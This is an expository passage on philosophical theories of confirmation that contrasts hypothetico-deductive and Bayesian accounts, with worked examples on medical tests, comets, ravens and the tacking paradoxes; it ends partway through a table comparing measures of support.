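# How Predictive Success Supports a Theory: Hypothetico-Deductive and Bayesian Accounts of Confirmation

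## What it means for evidence to support a theory

Confirmation is the support that evidence gives to a theory. The word is weaker in philosophy than in ordinary speech, since evidence can confirm a claim without proving it. In two examples from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction*, a positive allergy test confirms that a patient has the allergy, and dark clouds confirm that rain is coming, even though the test may be wrong and the clouds may pass. In confirmation theory, a branch of the philosophy of science, philosophers try to work out when evidence supports a theory and how strongly. They care most about scientific theories, which go far beyond what anyone has observed.

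Scientists often test a theory by working out something observable that should happen if the theory is true, and then checking whether it happens. In 1911 Albert Einstein predicted that the sun's mass would bend passing starlight. Astronomers saw the effect during the solar eclipse of May 29, 1919, and physicists, who had not expected it, took it as significant support for his general theory of relativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* opens with this episode. If T is the theory and E is the evidence, this appealing argument seems to have an invalid form: if T, then E; E; therefore T.

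Inferring a theory T from "if T, then E" and E is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. If a flat figure is a right triangle, its angles add up to 180 degrees, but a figure whose angles add up to 180 degrees may be some other triangle. Two related forms of argument are valid, as the textbook *Inferring and Explaining* explains with the same example. Given "if T, then E", one may infer E from T, or the falsity of T from the falsity of E. So a failed prediction can count decisively against a theory, provided the theory really does imply it, but a successful prediction does not prove the theory true. The philosopher Morris Raphael Cohen reportedly joked that logic textbooks have two parts, one on deduction, which exposes the fallacies, and one on induction, which endorses them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) retells the joke near its beginning, since much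 of the subject consists of attempts to answer it.

One answer is to weaken the conclusion. The mathematician George Pólya proposed that if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more credible. This is much closer to how scientists talk, but it needs a qualification, which Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau point out in *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. Suppose trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam run every 15 minutes on Mondays. Finding that they run every 15 minutes today doesn't make it more credible that today is Monday if they run that often on every other day too. A true consequence doesn't support a theory if it would have been just as likely were the theory false.

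### Theories, predictions and probabilities

In this literature, a theory is a claim about how some part of the world works, and "hypothesis" often means the same thing. Evidence is a statement of what someone has observed or measured. A prediction is an observable consequence of a theory, and it doesn't have to be about the future.

Few interesting theories imply anything observable by themselves. An astronomer who uses general relativity to predict the position of a dot on a photographic plate also has to assume that the telescope kept its focus and that the star's usual position is on record. Such assumptions are called auxiliary assumptions (A for short), and "if T, then E" is nearly always shorthand for "if T and A, then E."

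Philosophers have developed two main accounts of when evidence confirms a theory. On the hypothetico-deductive account, evidence confirms a theory when the theory and background assumptions together logically imply that evidence. On the Bayesian account, evidence confirms a theory when it raises the theory's probability.

By the probability of a theory, Bayesians mean a degree of belief. Someone who gives a theory a probability of 0.8 is 80% confident that it is true. The probability of a coin landing heads might be the share of heads in a long run of tosses, but a theory's probability can't be defined this way, because there is no long run of universes in some of which general relativity holds. For degrees of belief to be rational, they must at least obey the rules of probability, which require that none is negative and that they add up to 1 across a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities.

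A standard argument that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability uses bets. Suppose someone is 75% confident in a claim and 30% confident in its denial, and so pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. They have spent $105 and will collect $100 whatever happens. Critics reply that a sure loss is a practical defect and doesn't explain what is wrong with the beliefs themselves. Some Bayesians therefore argue from accuracy instead, on the grounds that for any set of degrees of belief that breaks the rules, there is another set that is closer to the truth however things turn out.

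### Bayes' theorem

Bayesian accounts of confirmation rely mainly on three probabilities. The prior, P(T), is how probable the theory is before the evidence is known. The posterior, P(T given E), is how probable the theory is once the evidence is known. The likelihood, P(E given T), is how probable the evidence is if the theory is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) acknowledges that "likelihood" is an unfortunate term, because in everyday English the likelihood of a theory would be its probability. Here it measures how strongly the theory predicts the evidence.

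Bayes' theorem connects the three:

P(T given E) = P(T) × P(E given T) / P(E)

The proof takes two lines. By definition, P(T given E) is the probability that T and E are both true, divided by the probability of E. And the probability that both are true is P(T) × P(E given T). The remaining term, P(E), is the probability of getting the evidence one way or another, with the theory true or with it false:

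P(E) = P(T) × P(E given T) + P(not-T) × P(E given not-T)

The theorem also has an odds form, which is often easier to use. The odds of a theory are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a theory with a probability of 0.75 has odds of 3 to 1.

P(T given E) / P(not-T given E) = [P(T) / P(not-T)] × [P(E given T) / P(E given not-T)]

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is the likelihood of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its likelihood under another, in this case T and not-T. A Bayes factor above 1 raises the theory's probability, and one below 1 lowers it. The Amsterdam trains have a Bayes factor of exactly 1, so they don't change the probability that it is Monday.

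Medical testing is an example where all the numbers are available. Suppose that 1% of a population has a disease, and that a test detects 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 5% of those who do not. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how probable is it that they have the disease?

In a group of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. The other 9,900 are healthy, and 495 of them test positive too. So of the 585 people who test positive, 90, or about 15%, have the disease. The odds form gives the same answer. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the Bayes factor is 90% divided by 5%, or 18, so the posterior odds are 18 to 99, which is a probability of about 15%.

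Many people, including doctors, expect a far higher figure. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* reports that when Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 160 gynecologists a similar task about breast cancer, 79% failed to solve it. Typical mistakes are ignoring how rare the disease is and confusing the probability of a positive result given the disease (90%) with the probability of the disease given a positive result. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* describes 1995 work by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showing that it helps to count people instead of multiplying percentages.

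Bayes' theorem relates probabilities that a person holds at a single time. It does not determine what they should believe after the test result arrives, so Bayesians add a rule called conditionalization. A person who learns E for certain, and nothing else, should make their new probability for T equal to their old P(T given E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the rule into steps, which can be illustrated with the 10,000 people. Before the result, the patient could be any of 90 ill people who test positive, 10 ill people who test negative, 495 healthy people who test positive or 9,405 healthy people who test negative. The positive result rules out both groups that test negative, so their probability drops to zero. The doctor then multiplies the probabilities of the two remaining groups by the same factor so that they add up to 1. The factor is the same because everyone in both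 groups tests positive, so the result gives no reason to change the ratio of 90 to 495 between them.

The rule assumes that the evidence is certain. Often it is not, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a version for those cases. Suppose the test strip is smudged and the doctor is only 80% sure that it shows a positive. The new probability of disease is then a weighted average: 80% of the probability given a positive result (about 15%) plus 20% of the probability given a negative one (about 0.1%), or roughly 12%.

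### A rise in probability and a high probability

Suppose a positive test raises the probability that a patient is ill from 1% to 15%. The result supports the hypothesis that the patient is ill, but the patient is still probably healthy. In *Confirmation*, Alan Hájek and James Joyce use the example of a positive AIDS test to distinguish two kinds of support. Evidence gives a hypothesis incremental support when it adds to the case for it, and absolute support when the total case, given that evidence, passes some threshold. Philosophers of science mostly mean incremental support when they speak of confirmation, so a theory that evidence has confirmed in this sense may still be very probably false.

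Evidence can also count against a hypothesis that remains probable. The positive result lowers the probability that the patient is healthy from 99% to about 85%, so it is evidence against good health, even though the patient is still probably healthy.

A posterior probability is also a poor guide to how strong the evidence was. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* describes a patient with a 5% chance of a broken scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. The CT scan detects 85% of such fractures and gives a false alarm in 25% of patients without one. A positive scan raises the chance of a fracture to about 15%, the same as in the disease example, but the scan's Bayes factor is only 3.4, against 18 for the disease test. The posteriors match because the fracture had a higher prior probability than the disease.

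Repeated evidence can make a hypothesis probable even when a single piece of evidence raises its probability but leaves it low. If the patient takes a second test with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first one's, another positive result multiplies the odds by 18 again and brings the probability of disease to about 77%. If the errors are not independent, the second result may add little, for instance because a harmless substance in the patient's blood sets off the test every time.

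In the incremental sense, if finding E would raise a theory's probability, then failing to find E must lower it, because the prior is an average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A forensic psychiatrist takes a child's report of abuse as confirming a father's guilt, but would also have taken the child's denial as confirming it, reasoning that violence had frightened the child into silence. Guilt could be probable after either answer, but the two answers cannot both make it more probable than it was before the child spoke.

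### Why some theories are hard to test

The probabilities in the disease example are easier to find than those in most of science. The 1% came from counting patients, and the error rates came from trying the test on people whose condition doctors already knew. Nobody can find a prior for general relativity by counting, and "not-T" covers every rival to a theory, including those nobody has thought of. For some theories, evidence is also scarce, or the available evidence hardly distinguishes the theory from its rivals. This can happen for at least four reasons.

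**The relevant conditions are out of reach.** Astronomers in Einstein's day could see stars close to the sun only during a total solar eclipse. They had to wait for one, and the observation came eight years after the first prediction. Waiting may never be enough to test string theory, because physicists generally expect its most distinctive effects at energies far beyond the reach of any existing particle accelerator.

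**The events happened once, in the past.** Human language evolved long ago, and speech does not fossilize. *The mystery of language evolution* (2014) argues that fossils and archaeological finds reveal nothing about how our earliest ancestors mentally represented language, and that studies of other animals offer virtually no relevant parallels. The paper acknowledges that others in the field see considerable progress. But if this assessment is right, even a definite theory of how language began could leave researchers with almost nothing to check. Cosmologists cannot rerun the events they study either, which matters for cosmic inflation, a proposed burst of expansion in the very early universe.

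Evidence that a theory implies supports it less if the theory can be adjusted to fit many outcomes. Physicists once disagreed over whether light consists of waves or particles. Wave theorists derived diffraction, the spreading of light around obstacles, from their main hypothesis and suitable auxiliary assumptions. Many particle theorists kept their own hypothesis and changed the assumptions around it until it implied the same facts. Both sides could then derive the evidence, but it did not support them equally, and it was fairly clear at the time that the particle theorists were repairing a weakness. Probability theory leads to the same conclusion, because a theory loose enough to allow several incompatible results must spread its probability over them and so cannot give each a high likelihood.

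**The predictions depend on doubtful auxiliary assumptions.** Researchers who study consciousness, for example, usually have to assume that people's reports are a fair guide to what they experience. The psychologist Paul Meehl describes a more ordinary case in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990). An experimenter has a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. The experimenter creates stress by falsely telling some students that they failed an exam, then has them make up stories about pictures and scores the stories for signs of a need for company. The prediction now depends on the bad news making students anxious and on the stories revealing what they want. But a strong student may disbelieve the grade or get angry, and a weak one may shrug it off. Meehl thought these assumptions were arguably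 as doubtful as the theory the experiment was meant to test.

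## The hypothetico-deductive account: support by true consequences

According to Simplicius, a sixth-century commentator on Aristotle, Plato set his pupils the task of finding regular motions from which the planets' wandering paths across the sky would follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the story as a possible origin of the hypothetico-deductive (H-D) way of thinking.

The standard H-D definition of confirmation has three clauses. Evidence E confirms a theory T, relative to background assumptions A, if and only if:

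- T and A are consistent with each other;
- T and A together logically imply E;
- A alone does not imply E.

If T and A did not have to be consistent, any evidence would support a theory that contradicted A, because a contradiction implies every statement. If A alone implied E, we would expect E whether or not T were true, so E would not support T. Similarly, E counts against T if T and A together imply that E is false but A alone does not. In all other cases, E is neutral.

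In *Hypothetico-Deductive Confirmation*, Sprenger (2011) illustrates the definition with Thomas Young's double-slit experiment. T is the claim that light behaves like a wave. A consists of two assumptions: that a beam of light passes through two slits in an opaque plate and lands on a screen, and that waves passing through two slits interfere. Interfering waves spread from each slit and overlap, strengthening each other where crest meets crest and canceling where crest meets trough. Together, T and A imply E, a pattern of light and dark bands on the screen. A is compatible with T but does not imply E by itself, since it leaves open whether light behaves like a wave. The bands therefore confirm the wave theory.

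Nobody had to decide beforehand how probable the wave theory was. Sprenger counts this as an advantage over the Bayesian account. Scientists often agree on how strong an argument for a theory is while disagreeing about how probable the theory is, and many models are so idealized that it is odd to ask how strongly anyone believes they are true.

### Black ravens and white shoes

In the 1940s Carl Hempel developed a different account, confirmation by instances. He started from a remark by Jean Nicod that a black raven favors the claim that all ravens are black. On Hempel's definition, evidence confirms a generalization if it implies that the generalization holds among the objects the evidence describes. For a single bird, "all ravens are black" means "if this bird is a raven, it is black." A report that the bird is a black raven implies this, so the report confirms the generalization.

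"All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven," and a white shoe is an instance of the second claim. If instances support a generalization and equivalent claims get the same support, the shoe confirms that all ravens are black, and one could gather evidence about ravens without observing any.

Hempel accepted the conclusion and tried to explain why it seems absurd. *The Paradoxes of Confirmation* (Sprenger, 2020) illustrates Hempel's reasoning with a gray bird that looks like a raven. If a genetic test shows that the bird is a crow, the generalization has survived a test it could have failed. The shoe seems irrelevant because we know from the start that it isn't a raven. This is a good explanation, but it doesn't fit Hempel's own definition of confirmation. "This is not a raven" logically implies "if this is a raven, it is black," so under that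 definition the shoe confirms the generalization even for someone who already knew it was a shoe.

The H-D account does better. "All ravens are black" doesn't imply that any given object is a black raven or a white shoe, so neither observation confirms it without background assumptions. If A includes the fact that a bird is a raven, the generalization implies that it is black, and finding that it is black counts as support. If A includes the fact that a bird is gray, the generalization implies that it isn't a raven, and confirming this with the genetic test counts as support. If A includes the fact that an object is a shoe, the generalization implies nothing about its color, so finding that it is white doesn't count as support.

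An instance of a generalization can even count against it. The statistician I. J. Good imagined two possible worlds, each with a million objects that are not ravens. One also has 100 ravens, all black, and the other has 1,000 black ravens and one raven of another color. An object picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, where the generalization is false. Someone who knows only that they live in one of the two worlds should therefore become less confident that all ravens are black if they pick an object at random and it is a black raven. Under Hempel's definition, the black raven supports the generalization, while on the H-D account it is neutral.

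Hempel's account also has trouble with theories about unobservable things. Newton's law of gravitation concerns forces and masses, but a report of spots on a telescope image mentions neither, so the report contains no instance of the law. On the H-D account, the law can imply the report when combined with assumptions about telescopes and planets.

### Irrelevant additions

If T and A imply E, then T, A and any further claim X also imply E, because adding a premise to a valid argument never makes it invalid. So on the hypothetico-deductive account, E confirms the combination of T and X as long as X is consistent with the rest. For example, Young's bands confirm the combined claim that light is a wave and the Earth is a disc.

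One can also tack something irrelevant onto the evidence. If T and A imply E, they also imply "E or F" for any F. The wave theory implies that the screen shows bands, so it also implies that either the screen shows bands or the Eiffel Tower is 324 meters high. Someone could establish this last statement by measuring the tower, and on the hypothetico-deductive account would thereby confirm the wave theory of light without observing any light. Philosophers call these two problems the tacking paradoxes.

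Theo Kuipers suggested that we can accept irrelevant additions to a theory because the added claim gets no support of its own. The bands confirm "light is a wave and the Earth is a disc" but not "the Earth is a disc," which doesn't imply them. This makes the problem less serious, but we still have to call an absurd combination confirmed.

Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that the account is hopeless because, with suitable background assumptions, any true evidence confirms any theory consistent with it. Suppose it rained in Lisbon yesterday, and take the theory that the moon is made of green cheese. In elementary logic, a conditional is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. So "if the moon is made of green cheese, it rained in Lisbon yesterday" is true, and we may add it to the background assumptions. The theory and this conditional together imply that it rained, but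 the conditional alone doesn't. On the hypothetico-deductive account, the rain therefore confirms the theory.

Sprenger replies that Glymour counts the evidence twice. The only reason to believe the conditional is that it rained, so the rain is used first to support a background assumption and then again as evidence. This is convincing, but it relies on a rule about where background assumptions may come from, which the three clauses don't include. As a matter of logic, some set of assumptions will still connect almost any theory to almost any evidence. Particle theorists of light, for example, adjusted their assumptions until they could derive diffraction. Philosophers who favor the H-D account therefore usually add a condition, such as that nobody used E in choosing T or A.

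### The next swan

Suppose an ornithologist checks a swan and finds that it is white. Given that the bird is a swan, "all swans are white" implies this, so on the H-D account the observation confirms the generalization. It does not confirm that the next swan will be white, because that prediction implies nothing about the swan already checked. Most people would say that the observation gives some reason to expect the next swan to be white, but on the H-D account even a million white swans would give none. The account also implies that seeing a black swan does not confirm that black swans exist. The sighting proves that they exist, but their existence doesn't imply that this particular bird is one of them.

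Gemes (1998), in *Hypothetico-Deductivism*, concluded from this that the account is fundamentally unsound, even if someone could repair its technical faults. Each white swan removes one possible counterexample but gives no support to the untested part of the generalization. Karl Popper, who rejected induction, held a similar view of testing and was content with it. The problem is serious for a theory with few tests, because most of what the theory implies is untested, and people usually want to know how far they can trust that part.

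An obvious remedy is to add Hempel's rule that whatever confirms a theory also confirms the theory's consequences, but combined with the three clauses, this rule lets an observation confirm unrelated claims. For example, "This swan is white and the moon consists of green cheese" implies that this swan is white, so a white swan confirms it. It also implies that the moon consists of green cheese, so by Hempel's rule the white swan confirms that too.

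### Chance and degree

Some theories don't imply their evidence because they give only probabilities. Suppose that, according to a theory, each electron fired from a certain apparatus has a 50% chance of being measured as "spin up", and half of the measured electrons are spin up. Gemes (2005), in *Hypothetico-Deductivism*, calls this a perfectly acceptable case of confirmation, but the H-D account excludes it. The theory allows any number of spin-up electrons, from none to all, so it doesn't imply that half will be. With 100 electrons, the chance of exactly 50 is only about 8% even if the theory is true.

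Gemes finds the same gap in detective work. Someone has shot Jones with a gun that belongs to his business partner, Smith. Only Smith's fingerprints are on the gun, and Smith had a motive. All this supports the hypothesis that Smith is the murderer, but the hypothesis doesn't imply that his fingerprints would be on the gun, since he could have worn gloves.

Sprenger points out that much of statistics follows the H-D pattern. Statisticians test whether data have the features they should have if a model is right, such as independent observations, and reject the model if they do not. But data that are very improbable on a model do not logically contradict it, so statisticians are using a looser standard than the three clauses.

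The account also has no degrees of support. If the hypothesis is that all mammals carry a certain gene, finding the gene in tigers and elephants seems to be better evidence than finding it in tigers and lions, which are much more alike. Since the hypothesis implies both findings, the H-D account does not distinguish between them.

### Repairs and what they cost

Most attempts to solve the tacking paradoxes still require T to imply E, but add that the implication must be relevant. Gerhard Schurz proposed a test for relevance in 1991. A conclusion is irrelevant if it contains a predicate (a word for a property or relation) that we could replace, in at least one place, with any other predicate and the inference would stay valid. For example, the wave theory implies that the screen shows bands or the Eiffel Tower is 324 meters high. This conclusion is irrelevant because the inference stays valid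 if we replace "324 meters high" with "purple" or any other predicate. A similar test applies to premises. "The Earth is a disc" is an irrelevant premise because the bands still follow if we change it to "the Earth is a cube." Schurz counts E as confirming T only if the inference has no irrelevant premises and no irrelevant conclusion.

The drawback is that confirmation now depends on wording. "The screen is striped" means the same as "the screen is striped or the screen is striped," but the longer version fails the test because its second "striped" could be replaced with anything. Schurz responded by first rewriting theory and evidence as sets of short, relevant consequences, which makes the definition much more complicated. Gemes adapted the definition to allow for background assumptions and found another problem. Suppose the hypothesis is that everything has a certain property, and the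 background already includes one thing that has it. Finding a second such thing then gives no support, because the background statement about the first is an idle premise.

Gemes's own repair uses the idea of a content part. C is a content part of T if T implies C, neither is a logical truth or a contradiction, and we can extend every way of making C true into a way of making T true. A "way of making C true" settles only the elementary facts on which the truth of C depends. Let T be "every ball in this box is white." Then "the first ball is white" is a content part of T, because we can extend a case in which the first ball is white by making the others white. "The first ball is white or it is raining" is not a content part of T, because it is also true if the first ball is black and it is raining, and nothing we add to that case will make every ball white. If E must be a content part of T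 and A, irrelevant alternatives in the evidence no longer cause trouble.

To handle irrelevant additions to a theory, Gemes divides the theory into axioms. Each axiom must be a content part of the theory, the axioms together must be equivalent to it, and none may contain content that the others already imply. Evidence confirms an axiom only if no division of the theory lets us derive the evidence without that axiom's content. Young's bands then confirm "light is a wave" but not "the Earth is a disc".

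Sprenger objects that it is sometimes unclear which divisions into axioms are natural, and that scientists may want to test a hypothesis that isn't an axiom of any larger theory. He proposes that evidence confirms a whole theory only if the theory divides into content parts that are all at risk if the prediction fails. He considers this simpler than the definitions of Schurz and Gemes, but it is still much more complicated than the three clauses.

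Park found a stranger problem for Gemes. Take a theory with two axioms, that all dogs are mammals and that if Lassie is a mammal, it is raining in Seoul. Given that Lassie is a dog, the theory implies that it is raining in Seoul, and the derivation needs both axioms. So by Gemes's definition, rain in Seoul confirms that all dogs are mammals. Gemes answers that the support holds only relative to this theory, and that the oddity comes from the theory's strange second axiom. That seems right, but it means that we can use the definition to identify which parts of a theory a prediction depends on without learning whether those parts were believable.

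By 2005 Gemes had come to accept that seeing a white swan confirms that the next swan will be white. Once a definition blocks irrelevant additions, one can safely add the rule that evidence for a theory also supports the theory's consequences. A white swan confirms that all swans are white, and therefore that the next one will be, but it no longer confirms anything about green cheese. Gemes now thinks the H-D account describes many cases of confirmation well, but not all, because it still doesn't cover theories that give only probabilities.

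Even the restricted rule may be too permissive. News that a company's revenues rose last year gives some support to the hypothesis that revenues rose at every company in its industry, which implies that a competitor's revenues rose. But the company may have taken customers from that competitor, so the same news can make it less likely that the competitor's revenues rose.

### The Bayesian reply to tacking

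Bayesians usually accept that E confirms the combination of T and an irrelevant claim, but argue that it confirms the combination less than it confirms T alone. Suppose T has a probability of 0.2 and implies E, which has a probability of 0.5. Learning E raises the probability of T to 0.4. Now let X be an unrelated claim with a probability of 0.5, such as that a coin will land heads. The probability of T and X together is 0.1 before learning E and 0.2 after. This is an increase of 0.1, compared with 0.2 for T alone, and the probability of X stays at 0.5.

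However, whether the combination gets less support depends on how we measure support. Sprenger notes that if we divide the posterior by the prior, T and the combination get equal support, because both probabilities have doubled. If we use the Bayes factor for a hypothesis against its denial, the combination again gets less support.

| Measure of support | T | T and X |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior minus prior | 0.2 | 0.1 |
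| Posterior divided by prior | 2 | 2 |
| Bayes factor | 2.67 | 2.25 |

Schurz also finds the reply insufficient because a low degree of support doesn't show whether part of the hypothesis is irrelevant. Suppose someone rolls a die and reports an even number. This raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 50%, it does the same for the hypothesis that the die shows a four or a six and that it will rain tomorrow. Every measure that depends only on the prior and posterior probabilities therefore gives both hypotheses the same degree of support, even though the second includes a claim about the weather, which the die roll has no bearing on.

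Schurz also considers cases in which someone tacks X directly onto the evidence. "I feel good" raises the probability of "I feel good and you feel bad," but only because the first half is now certain. We would expect no confirmation here, but the Bayesian reply still allows some. Schurz therefore asks for "genuine confirmation," which in its full form requires E to raise the probability of every content part of the hypothesis that goes beyond E.

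This requirement matters for theories with untestable parts. T and X together can never be more probable than X alone. If no evidence bears on X, its probability stays at 0.5, so the probability of the combination cannot rise above 0.5, however many of T's predictions come true.

### How scientists describe their tests

Mizrahi, in *Hypothesis Testing in Scientific Practice*, looked for signs of the two accounts in scientists' writing. He searched publications from 12 subjects in the JSTOR database for "hypothesis" and "theory," and counted how often certain terms appeared within ten words of them. He treated "consequence," "implication," "entailment" and "refutation" as signs of a deductive view of testing, and "prediction," "forecast," "expectation" and "strong support" as signs of an inductive one.

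Inductive terms were significantly more common than deductive terms in all three life sciences he examined, and in psychology, sociology and statistics. Deductive terms were more common in mathematics. In anthropology, inductive terms were more common near "hypothesis" and deductive terms near "theory." The physical sciences showed no clear pattern. Astronomy, chemistry and physics showed no significant difference near "hypothesis." Near "theory," inductive terms were more common in astronomy and physics but not in chemistry. Small samples may explain some of this, since the database held 781 publications in chemistry and more than 1.3 million in the biological sciences.

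The bigger difficulty is that the word "prediction" fits both accounts. Mizrahi counts it as inductive because he draws on the view that a successful prediction supports a hypothesis when it would have been improbable otherwise. But on the H-D account, a prediction is what a scientist deduces from a theory. A biologist who writes that she tested a prediction of kin selection theory could be following either account, so the counts are weak evidence about which one scientists have in mind.

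## The Bayesian account: how a true prediction raises a theory's probability

If a theory T implies some evidence E, then E is certain to occur if T is true, so the likelihood P(E given T) is 1. Bayes' theorem then reduces to a division:

P(T given E) = P(T) / P(E)

If T has some chance of being true and E is not yet certain, then P(E) is less than 1, and dividing P(T) by it gives a larger number. So a true prediction must raise the theory's probability, and the less expected E was, the larger the increase. If E was already certain, dividing by 1 changes nothing, so the account has trouble explaining how evidence that scientists knew before they had the theory can support it.

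Suppose an astronomer gives a theory of a comet's orbit a probability of 0.1. She thinks that if the theory is false, the comet is equally likely to return at any time in the next hundred years. The theory might imply only that the comet will return in an even-numbered year, which has a probability of 0.5 if the theory is false. Or it might imply that the comet will return within a particular five-year period (0.05) or a particular period of about five weeks (0.001). The table shows how probable the theory becomes if the comet returns as predicted.

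| Prediction | P(E given not-T) | P(E) | P(T given E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-numbered year | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Particular five years | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.69 |
| Particular five weeks | 0.001 | 0.1009 | 0.99 |

P(E) is never lower than P(T), because E occurs whenever T is true. In the last row, nearly all of P(E) comes from cases where T is true, so T becomes almost certain when E occurs.

A theory may remain improbable even after a surprising prediction comes true. If the astronomer had started with a prior of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the success of the five-year prediction would have raised the theory's probability to only about 0.02.

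How surprising E is also depends on the theory's rivals. Suppose another theory, with a prior of 0.3, implies that the comet will return in the same five years, and that E still has a probability of 0.05 if both theories are false. P(E) is now 0.43. When the comet returns, the first theory rises to 0.23 instead of 0.69, and its rival rises to 0.70. The rival is still three times as probable as the first theory. Evidence that two theories imply can support both, even if they contradict each other, but it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

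The result also helps with Hempel's raven paradox. Suppose that if "all ravens are black" is false, one raven in ten is another color. The chance that a randomly picked raven is black is then 100% if the generalization is true and 90% if it is false, so finding a black one has a Bayes factor of 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.11. Someone who instead picks a random object that isn't black will almost certainly find that it isn't a raven, whether or not all ravens are black. This finding also supports the generalization, but its Bayes factor is so close to 1 that the support is negligible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this reasoning to explain why studying ravens is a better test than studying shoes.

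### More than one prediction

Suppose the comet theory implies a second event, which also has a probability of 0.05 if the theory is false. If the two events are independent when the theory is false, the probability that both occur is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. Observing both raises the theory's probability from 0.1 to about 0.98.

The astronomer gets the same answer by taking the predictions one at a time. Each has a Bayes factor of 20, so the odds on the theory rise from 1:9 to 20:9 and then to 400:9. The first success raises the theory's probability by 0.59, to 0.69. She then gives the second event a probability of about 0.71, so it is no longer surprising, and it raises the theory's probability by only 0.29. Once a theory is more likely true than false, each further success of the same strength adds less than the one before, because less doubt remains. A theory that starts out very improbable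 can gain more from its second success than from its first. With a prior of 0.001, the first would add about 0.02 and the second about 0.27.

Independence often fails. In the previous section's example, the hypothesis that all mammals carry a certain gene seems to get more support from tigers and elephants than from tigers and lions. Suppose the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.1. Suppose also that if it is false, tigers have a 50% chance of carrying the gene, and that if they do carry it, lions have a 95% chance of carrying it too, but elephants only 60%. Finding the gene in tigers and lions then raises the hypothesis's probability to 0.19, while finding it in tigers and elephants raises it to 0.27. The hypothesis implies both results, but the tiger and elephant result supports it more because that result was less probable if the hypothesis was false.

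Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, compares two explanations of why varied evidence supports a theory better. Paul Horwich's explanation is that varied evidence eliminates more rivals. A thousand black ravens seen in France don't count against the hypothesis that ravens are black in France and white elsewhere. That hypothesis and the claim that all ravens are black both imply all these observations, so no number of French ravens can make the general claim nearly certain unless the rival was already very improbable. A few black ravens from Asia and North America would refute the rival.

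John Earman's explanation is that observations of different kinds give less reason to expect one another. After one black French raven is observed, a second is more probable than a black Australian one. The Australian raven is therefore more surprising and gives more support. Strevens suggests that the two explanations may be formally equivalent, but finds Earman's less helpful because it does not explain why some observations are more closely connected than others.

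On either explanation, what counts as varied evidence depends on which rival hypotheses someone takes seriously. In an example from Strevens, a person thinks that either all ravens are black, or only those seen on Wednesdays are, or only those seen on Sundays are. That person should observe ravens on different days of the week but needn't look in different places. This seems absurd to us because of what we already know about birds. Bayes' theorem doesn't supply that knowledge, so a scientist who has missed a plausible rival may collect evidence that seems varied but doesn't test that rival.

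### Theories that only make the evidence probable

If T doesn't imply E, P(E given T) is less than 1, but Bayes' theorem still applies. E supports T if E is more probable when T is true than when T is false, even if E is improbable in both cases.

The Bayesian account can handle the electron example that was a problem for the H-D account. The theory gave only about an 8% chance of finding exactly 50 spin-up electrons out of 100. Suppose that if the theory is false, every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Each number then has a chance of about 1%, so finding exactly 50 has a Bayes factor of about 8, which raises the probability of a theory with a prior of 10% to 47%. The theory also allows 70, but gives it a chance of only about 0.002%, so finding 70 would have lowered the theory's probability to about 0.03%.

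When a theory only makes the evidence probable, whether the evidence supports it can depend on the priors. Strevens imagines someone who has never seen a raven and considers three hypotheses equally probable: that any given raven is certain to be black, has an even chance of being black, or is certain not to be. The table shows how the probability of each hypothesis changes as the person sees black ravens.

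| | Before any raven | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to be black | 33% | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| Even chance | 33% | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| Certain not to be black | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Next raven is black | 50% | 83% | 90% | 94% |

The first black raven doesn't change the probability of the even-chance hypothesis, because the hypothesis gives a black raven a probability of 50%, the same as the observer's overall probability. The second black raven lowers the hypothesis's probability, because by then the observer's overall probability of a black raven has risen to 83%. If the observer had started with a prior of 50% for "certain not to be black" and 25% for each of the others, the first raven would have raised the even-chance hypothesis from 25% to 33%. So two people can agree on all the likelihoods and disagree about whether a result counts for or against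 a hypothesis. But if a theory implies the result, they must agree that the result supports it, provided that both gave the theory some chance beforehand and neither was already certain of the result.

The last row bears on the problem of the next swan. On the H-D account, observed white swans give no reason to expect the next one to be white. In the Bayesian example, the black ravens make it more probable that the next raven will be black, because they favor hypotheses on which black ravens are common. However, this depends on the observer's priors. Someone who gave a high prior to "the first three ravens are black and the rest are white" would draw a different conclusion from the same three ravens.

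### Measuring how much support evidence gives

There are several ways to turn a rise in probability into a degree of support. The difference measure subtracts the prior from the posterior. The likelihood-ratio measure is the Bayes factor for T against not-T. The relative-distance measure, which Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez proposed in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* (2007), compares the rise with the largest rise that was possible:

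relative distance = [P(T given E) − P(T)] / [1 − P(T)]

If E lowers the theory's probability, the denominator is P(T) instead, because the probability can fall by at most P(T). The measure therefore runs from −1, when E refutes the theory, to 1, when E proves it.

Suppose three pieces of evidence each support a different theory. The measures disagree about which theory gets the most support.

| Change in probability | Difference | Likelihood ratio | Relative distance |
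|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1: 0.50 to 0.80 | **0.30** | 4 | 0.60 |
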